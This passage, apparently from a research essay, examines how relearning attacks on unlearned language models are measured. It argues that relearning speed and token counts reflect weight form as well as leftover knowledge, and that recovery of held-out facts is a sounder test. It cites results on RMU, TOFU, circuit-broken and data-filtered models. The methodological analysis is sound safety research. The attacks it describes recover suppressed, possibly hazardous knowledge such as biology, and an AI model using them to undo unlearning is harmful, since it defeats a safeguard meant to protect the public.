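The objection applies to any experiment that infers knowledge from the steps, tokens or computing an attack needs. This includes savings scores, the token counts of Glarou and Jaggi, and the resources Maiwald and colleagues needed to restore performance in filtered protein models, if someone reads these figures as amounts of missing knowledge. The figures are still useful measures of what a particular attack requires. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* is especially vulnerable to the objection because it treats slow relearning as a sign that little of the data's influence remains. Its mathematical bound depends on the curvature of the loss, and rewriting the weights can change that curvature without changing the model's outputs.

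Comparing scores after a fixed number of updates also compares speed, since each score depends on how far the model has got by then. The two students trained by Lee and colleagues had nearly the same outputs but different weights. Besides surviving facts and surviving features, this difference in form could also explain why the converted student relearned faster.

Experimenters can't try every form of a model, but they can search equally hard for fast learning in each model and compare the best results. Chen and colleagues come close to doing this on TOFU. Across five learning rates, the never-trained control's extraction strength never rose above 0.135, while the RMU model's reached 0.611. After five passes through the attack text at one of those rates, the control had reached 0.126 and the RMU model 0.936. Form alone could explain this gap only if the control had a much faster-learning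 form whose speed no single learning rate can reproduce. That is possible, but surviving knowledge is a simpler explanation.

A positive result on held-out facts doesn't depend on speed. Rewriting the weights adds no information to them, and the attack text doesn't help with the held-out answers. If a model in any form gives those answers at a rate well above chance, they must have been in its weights. The same is true when knowledge returns after training on text about another subject, as the circuit-broken model's biology knowledge did after training on WikiText.

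All examples in the model Z = aX follow one rule, so training on any of them teaches the rest, and the model is not a counterexample. Suppose instead that a model stores 100 independent facts, each with its own weight and a random label of +1 or −1, and that unlearning has set every weight to zero. An attacker who trains the model on 80 of the facts can make it answer all 80 correctly after one step, which looks like perfect recovery. The weights for the other 20 facts are still zero, so the model does no better than chance on them.

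A low score on held-out facts is easier to misread, because the form of a model's weights may slow relearning so much that knowledge still in them doesn't show up in the score within the attacker's budget. The slowed unfiltered model scored 42.7% on the held-out questions after the attack, slightly below the filtered model's 45.3%, even though when the attack began its weights still contained all the biology it had learned.
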